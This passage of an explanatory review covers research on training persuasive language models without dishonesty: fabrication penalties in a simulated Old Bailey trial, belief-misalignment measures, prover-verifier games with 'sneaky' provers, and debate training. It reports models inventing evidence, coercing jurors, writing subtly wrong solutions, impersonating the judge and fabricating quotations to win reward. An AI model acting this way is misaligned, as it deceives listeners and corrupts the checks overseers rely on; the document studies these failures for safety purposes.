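The penalty worked, in that the models became both more persuasive and less dishonest, which none of the other remedies achieved. But it also removed most of the gain in persuasiveness. If the penalised models started from roughly the same belief shifts as the others, they finished at about 0.62 and 0.47, compared with 0.86 for both models without the penalty.

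Not all of that difference is a loss, because much of the 0.86 came from fabricated evidence. Some defendants were presumably innocent, and an honest prosecutor with weak evidence should fail to persuade a stubborn juror. These numbers don't establish how persuasive a skilled, honest prosecutor could have been. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models did not explore enough good strategies. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's games helped, especially for the larger model, and brought the trade-off between persuasion and honesty level with that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Starting from the model's own clean games made almost no difference by the end.

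The effect of clean demonstrations fades when the reward favours dishonesty, but they seem to give a penalised model a better alternative to dishonest tactics.

After training on GPT-5.4-mini's games with the penalty, Qwen3-4B stuck closely to the constable's evidence in the trial of Ackerman and Gutteridge and no longer presented a note or video. The juror's belief in their guilt was 0.35 after one round, lower than with the fabricating prosecutor, and 0.82 after two, enough to convict.

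That speech still has flaws as an argument. Ackerman's wife had testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself and didn't know how it got to the back, which complicates the charge of theft. The prosecutor never mentions this in the two rounds that the paper prints. The prosecutor also stresses that Gutteridge's door had its key on the outside, although a key on the outside would have let anyone in. The auditor has no category for leaving out awkward evidence or drawing a weak inference, so the model wasn't penalised for either.

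### A second fabrication costs nothing

Wei and colleagues found that the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion in the house-viewing and nutrition conversations as well as in court. How the penalty is calculated may help explain this, but that is an inference they did not test.

The auditor's flag for false information is either on or off, so a prosecutor who invents a witness, a note and a video loses 0.3, the same as one who invents only a witness. Suppose an honest speech would move the juror by 0.40, and the first, second and third fabrications add 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The table compares the reward under the actual rule with the reward if 0.3 were deducted for each fabrication.

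| Fabricated claims | Belief shift | Reward, one charge per tactic | Reward, one charge per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

Under the actual rule, a single fabrication lowers a model's reward, but three raise it. A model that starts with about one fabrication per game, as these did, can therefore increase its reward by either stopping or fabricating more, and in this example fabricating more increases it further. If each fabricated claim were penalised separately, honesty would always get the highest reward. The auditor already lists fabricated claims individually, so a developer could make this change without building anything new, though a model might then learn to pack several fabrications into one claim.

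GRPO could make the problem worse because it scores each speech relative to the others in its group. If every speech in the group receives the same penalty for dishonesty, the penalty cancels out, and the speech with the most convincing fabrications scores highest.

Coercion is different because removing it weakens the speech so little. The trained Qwen3-8B ended one trial by telling the juror that the probability of guilt was "98% or higher". Deleting that sentence avoids a 0.3 penalty and leaves the case against the defendant intact, whereas deleting an invented confession removes the case. Using three different tactics incurs a 0.9 penalty, equal to the maximum reward available from the stubborn juror, so the model has a strong incentive to use fewer *kinds* of tactic but much less incentive to use the remaining ones less forcefully.

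The main results also miss repeated use of the same tactic. The 56.7% and the other reductions are in the number of distinct tactics per game, so a model that went from one fabrication to six would show no change. During training on belief shift alone, the total number of uses did rise without a matching rise in the number of distinct tactics.

Other explanations are possible. The auditor is told to give the prosecutor the benefit of the doubt on unsupported claims, so some inventions will escape the penalty. Slight misrepresentation is also hard to distinguish from fair summary, while telling a juror what probability to report is easy to recognise. And if some fabrication really is confusion, a penalty would do less to reduce it.

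A larger penalty might also have helped, but Wei and colleagues describe results only for 0.3. Their goal was a constraint, but they used a fixed penalty instead, so a tactic still increases the reward if it moves the juror by more than 0.3. Since the stubborn juror can move by at most 0.9, a penalty of 0.9 per tactic would remove any net gain from using one, if the auditor caught every case.

### One model as juror and auditor

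The same Qwen model judged how far the juror's belief moved and whether the speech was honest. If it misses something as a juror, it may well miss it as an auditor too. In the theft trial, for instance, Qwen3-4B's unpenalised speech claimed that only Gutteridge could get into the back room, even though the key was on the outside. A model that misses why the key matters will be more convinced of his guilt and less likely to flag the distortion, so the reward would favour the distortions that this model misses.

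There are some safeguards. The auditor has the list of evidence, which the juror doesn't, and the PhD students' review suggests that the auditor rarely makes blatant mistakes. Wei and colleagues also tested the trained prosecutors on a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the comparison between remedies came out much the same. But that test changed only the juror, so it doesn't address the shared blind spot, which concerns the auditor.

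It is also weak evidence about human jurors, because language models resemble one another more than they resemble people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, the original poster had credited only one reply with changing their mind. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their agreement with the posters (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 did best. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the humans.

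The models tended to give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise or a cited authority. They also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, although people responded better to replies that brought in new material.

It is hard to say what this means for fabrication. An invented forensic expert might impress a simulated juror more than a human juror, but an invented letter is also new material, which people seem to like. Reddit posters weighing a single reply are also in a different position from jurors hearing a case. It is safer to conclude that a belief-shift reward from a simulated reader is a rough measure of persuasion, so a dishonesty penalty of 0.3 that deters fabrication with one juror model may be too small with another, or with people.

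### Rewarding what the listener ends up believing

Checking the speaker's sentences misses the wife's testimony that the prosecutor left out. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, checked the listener instead. Their main training task is the house viewing that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. A seller knows five facts about a house, such as whether it has a garage and whether the neighbourhood is quiet, and tries to persuade a buyer to visit. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each fact. The measure, which they call belief misalignment, is:

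belief misalignment = (wrong beliefs after the conversation − wrong beliefs before it) ÷ number of messages from the seller

If the buyer starts with one wrong belief out of five and has three after four messages, the score is (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. A seller who corrects the buyer's mistakes gets a negative score. The results below use a version rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a score above zero doesn't necessarily mean the buyer ended up worse informed.

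Measuring belief misalignment catches statements that are true but misleading. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The laptop has no touchscreen. The agent scored zero on a count of deceptive statements, but the customer left believing that the laptop had everything they wanted, and belief misalignment was high. When 20 people rated 60 conversations for deception, their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.61 with a count of falsehoods.

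Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They compared several methods, including PPO and REINFORCE, which are reinforcement learning methods, and KTO, which learns from examples marked good or bad:

| Model or training | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard chat version of the model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
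| Imitation of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO for low deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE for low deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO for low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best result, 0.11, is 77.6% below the chat version's 0.49. This reduction is larger than the one Wei and colleagues achieved, but the two figures measure different things, and the conditions were easier. The paper describes a reward that combines success with a penalty for deception, yet the label on its best run refers only to low deception. If that run did not reward the seller for persuading the buyer, the seller had little reason to mislead.

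The training evidently never put much pressure on the seller to persuade, since the KTO run for success alone left it less successful than the original model. The run for both aims came out almost the same as the KTO run for low deception alone, but this can't show whether the seller would stay honest under strong pressure to persuade. In the Old Bailey game that pressure was strong, and a good part of the distortion remained despite the penalty.

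Abdulhai and colleagues write that PPO achieved its reduction without a significant sacrifice in performance. Success fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although scores varied widely between conversations. Imitating filtered dialogues looks better for a developer who needs sales, since it halved belief misalignment relative to the chat version with almost no loss of success. However, no persuasion training followed it, and in the Old Bailey game such training weakened the effect of the clean demonstrations.

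Asking for honesty was unreliable here too. Telling the chat version to be honest about the house raised its belief misalignment from 0.49 to 0.65, but the same instruction lowered a Gemma model's from 0.40 to 0.33.

A reward based on the listener's beliefs could deal with the Station Road draft, in which every sentence is true. After reading it, a simulated resident could answer a few factual questions, such as how many collisions there were before and after the new limit and whether anything else had changed on the road. If the resident guessed that collisions had gone from 40 to 60, when they had gone from two to three, the writer's reward would fall. However, the developer has to know beforehand which facts matter and have the true answers. That is manageable for five facts about a house, but for a political argument the list of questions could be very long, and it could never include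 whether the council should lower the limit.

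## Does training against a deceptive opponent make the correctness reward more reliable?

Training against a deceptive opponent makes the correctness reward more reliable in school mathematics, where an answer key shows which solutions are wrong. It is unknown whether this would work for arguments about policy or ethics, because they have no answer key.

A model in training can learn what gets past a fixed checker, and training against a deceptive opponent is meant to address this weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those judgments. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning step by step. When it could reason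 normally, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was about 9 to 13 points instead of 74. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

### How the prover-verifier game works

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the checker as well, using grade-school word problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads each solution without the answer key and scores how likely it is to be right.

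The prover's prompt gives it one of two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The team trains the verifier on solutions it has checked against the key, half of them right and half wrong, so that the verifier learns to score the right ones higher.
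2. The team freezes the verifier and trains the prover in both roles with reinforcement learning.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training examples for the next round. Both models then start again from their original state.

The reward that worked best compares each solution with the others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role:

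*s* = verifier's score − average score of the group

If *s* is above zero, the helpful prover gets *s* for a right answer and −*s* for a wrong one, and the sneaky prover gets the reverse. If *s* is zero or below, either prover gets −1. The table shows these rewards for four invented solutions with an average score of 1.5.

| Solution | Verifier's score | *s* | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
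|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, very convincing | 3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Unlike the fixed penalty in the Old Bailey experiments, this reward penalizes a wrong answer with an above-average score more heavily the more convincing it is. Because of its flat −1, a right but unconvincing solution earns less than a wrong one that is slightly more convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this flaw because the flat −1 made training work better.

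They also tried a strict gate, which gave the helpful prover the verifier's score for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. The verifiers didn't steadily become harder to fool. This is probably because the helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles, so a verifier could learn to recognise the sneaky style instead of finding mistakes. Mouchel and colleagues' fallacy pairs carry the same risk, because ChatGPT wrote the bad arguments but not the good ones.

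The paper also proves a theorem about an idealised game in which the verifier moves first and the provers, which can write anything, respond as well as possible. At equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every incorrect solution. Real models can't write just anything, and nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

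### Results on school mathematics

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on correctness alone. It became accurate but started solving each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The helpful prover trained in the game kept producing readable solutions.

The verifier became harder to fool. The team used three rewards to train new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack on a verifier from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks for several more rounds. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were wrong.

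Verifiers much smaller than this made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Systems such as RebuttalAgent may have the same problem, because the grader is an earlier version of the model it trains.

The sneaky solutions became subtler as well. An early one discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of working out how many glasses are left. In a later one, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint and each gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. The rest of the working is correct. Not every late solution was this subtle, and one gives the number of days in November as 11.

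To test whether people could follow the solutions, the team gave 75 paid checkers 45 seconds to judge each one. Checkers became slower and less accurate as correctness-only training went on, but faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training with the game went on. By the end, they judged these about as well as the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover was much better at maths. A small verifier was therefore a reasonable substitute for a person with limited time.

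In an earlier pilot, people also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. The evidence is weak because the pilot had only ten checkers, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have got tired or learned from practice. If the effect is real, the game produces a model that can mislead people on request. The helpful and sneaky provers are one model with different prompts, so releasing the helpful one also releases the sneaky one. Someone developing a model to write persuasive arguments would therefore have good reason to train the two provers as separate models.

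Training for readability also reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained on correctness alone.

### One model to solve, another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn an unreadable solution into a readable one, and Kim and Lee built such a model. They first train a solver for correctness alone. The second model, called the translator, then rewrites the solver's solutions in clear steps. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it sees the right answer and must argue convincingly for a wrong one. As before, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

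Their theorem again concerns an idealised game in which the verifier moves first. The players are at equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts that translator's right answers and rejects every wrong answer that anyone could write. The solver doesn't have to be right, because the faithful translator passes on any mistake and the verifier catches it. But the proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, that the translators can write anything, and that the answer to every problem is known.

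In practice, Kim and Lee used a Llama model with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion as verifier. They tested accuracy on 1,024 new problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so rewriting barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game favors the translator, which starts from a finished solution, while the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain much of the prover's low score.

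They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and one of their examples gives reason to doubt it. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes down 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. The only real difference is the final number, so a reader has to do the missing sum to know which is right.

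When the solver is wrong, the practical reward also favours making its mistakes at least slightly convincing. A faithful translation gets −2 if it scores below average with the verifier. If it scores above average, the penalty is only its standardised score, which can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four.

A developer could divide argument writing in the same way, with one model assembling the evidence and another turning it into a readable case. Checking that the writer has kept the reasoning would be harder than comparing two numbers. Suppose the first model's notes on Mill Road say that a lower speed limit would probably reduce deaths, and the leaflet says that it will save a child's life. Both recommend the lower limit, so comparing only the conclusions would miss the exaggeration. To catch it, the check would have to compare every premise and how confidently each text states it.

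### The missing answer key

Kirchner and colleagues expect their game to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope that training on many subjects with answer keys would carry over to subjects without answer keys, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this.

For arguments, even a complete answer key might not help, because the game labels final answers and not reasoning. This works tolerably in maths, where bad working seldom produces the right number, but a bad argument can easily reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose everyone agreed that the council should lower the limit on Mill Road. The Anna draft reaches that conclusion and convinces people, so it would earn the helpful prover a high reward, while a careful case against lowering the limit would count as sneaky. A model that has to write for both sides needs a label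 for the quality of the case, whichever side it takes.

Zhou made judges much harder to fool without an answer key by having them commit to their own answer before using the one they were judging. These judges accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when they were told to recompute the answer without committing first. But this method has the same problem, because a judge that first made up its mind about the speed limit on Mill Road would mark down every argument for the other side.

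### What could stand in for the key?

The sneaky writer could instead try to slip an invented claim into an argument based on a fixed evidence file, like the one in the Old Bailey game. Training the checker on the inventions it missed might make a fabrication penalty more reliable. But a writer can also mislead people while keeping to the file, and a fabrication penalty wouldn't catch that.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much a debater can sway people by exploiting their cognitive biases. They created debates about detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and neither could add facts to the story. In most of the debates, the team rewrote one side's speeches to use fallacies, jargon, extra length or anchoring. Each of 369 people read one debate and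 chose a suspect. The rewriting moved choices 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

The team kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one language model, so this isn't the average effect of such rhetoric. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which may account for some of the effect. The study was too small to confirm an effect for fallacies alone (7.1 points) or any other single technique. On the other hand, a persuasion reward would train debaters to find out what works on people, and these debaters had no such training.

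Another substitute is to check claims one at a time. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic model identifies a requirement that a text probably fails to meet. An outside validator checks whether the text meets it, and the result trains both the writer and the critic. For Mill Road, the critic might flag the claim that police records show nine speeding cars, and the validator could look this up. The critic gets better at finding the weakest claim, so the validator doesn't have to check them all. However, this would catch the Station Road draft only if the critic's requirement covered the roadworks and the validator had information about them.

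A developer could also pick out the factual questions within a dispute, such as whether a lower speed limit would reduce collisions on Mill Road. That would leave out whether fewer collisions are worth forty seconds of everyone's time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between AI models than after hearing from a single AI adviser, even when they already held strong views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates about little-known scientific and technological developments raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed, which matters because most of the training methods here rely on them. None of the debaters in these studies had trained against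 each other.

Planting the flaws brings the correctness reward closer to measuring cogency. A sneaky writer could take a good argument and break one step in it. The developer would then know which version was worse without having to decide who was right about the speed limit. Someone would still have to judge that the original was good and that the edit damaged it. The sneaky writer would also need to match the original's style, or the checker might learn to spot the style instead of the flaw, as it did under the strict gate.

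### Training critics without a key

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a writer and a critic against each other. One Gemini model played both roles, solving competition-style maths problems and criticising the solutions. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the writer, the writer got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The team used an answer key only to measure the results.

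Adding an opposing critic can make a fixed judge more reliable, at least in maths. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the writer learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions included text in which it posed as the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and declined much less afterwards. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.

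The critic itself wasn't honest. It was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because winning earned it more reward. Against a judge the team had weakened further, it routinely invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. It also won almost every time with long-winded criticism until the team imposed a word limit. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge.

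Another experiment did use the answer key, rewarding the critic for persuading the judge of the true verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to recognise correct solutions quite well when that was its only task. So persuading a judge of the truth seems to be a separate skill from recognising it, even in maths.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when critics help a judge, using code and logic puzzles without training the models. Critics improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. On a contested question, a developer would struggle to establish that the critic was more accurate than the judge.

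*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics for writing tasks that have no answer key. A judge model rewards a critique if it identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and the text improves in that respect. But the reward doesn't measure soundness, because what counts as a real weakness depends on the judge model's assessment.

For moral questions, one could define a sneaky argument as one that the model itself disagrees with. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' views on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, then had the models debate without further training. The models persuaded a judge more often when defending their recorded view. But when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those against the debater's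 own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. A verifier trained to reject arguments that the writer disagreed with might therefore learn to penalize some of the better ones.
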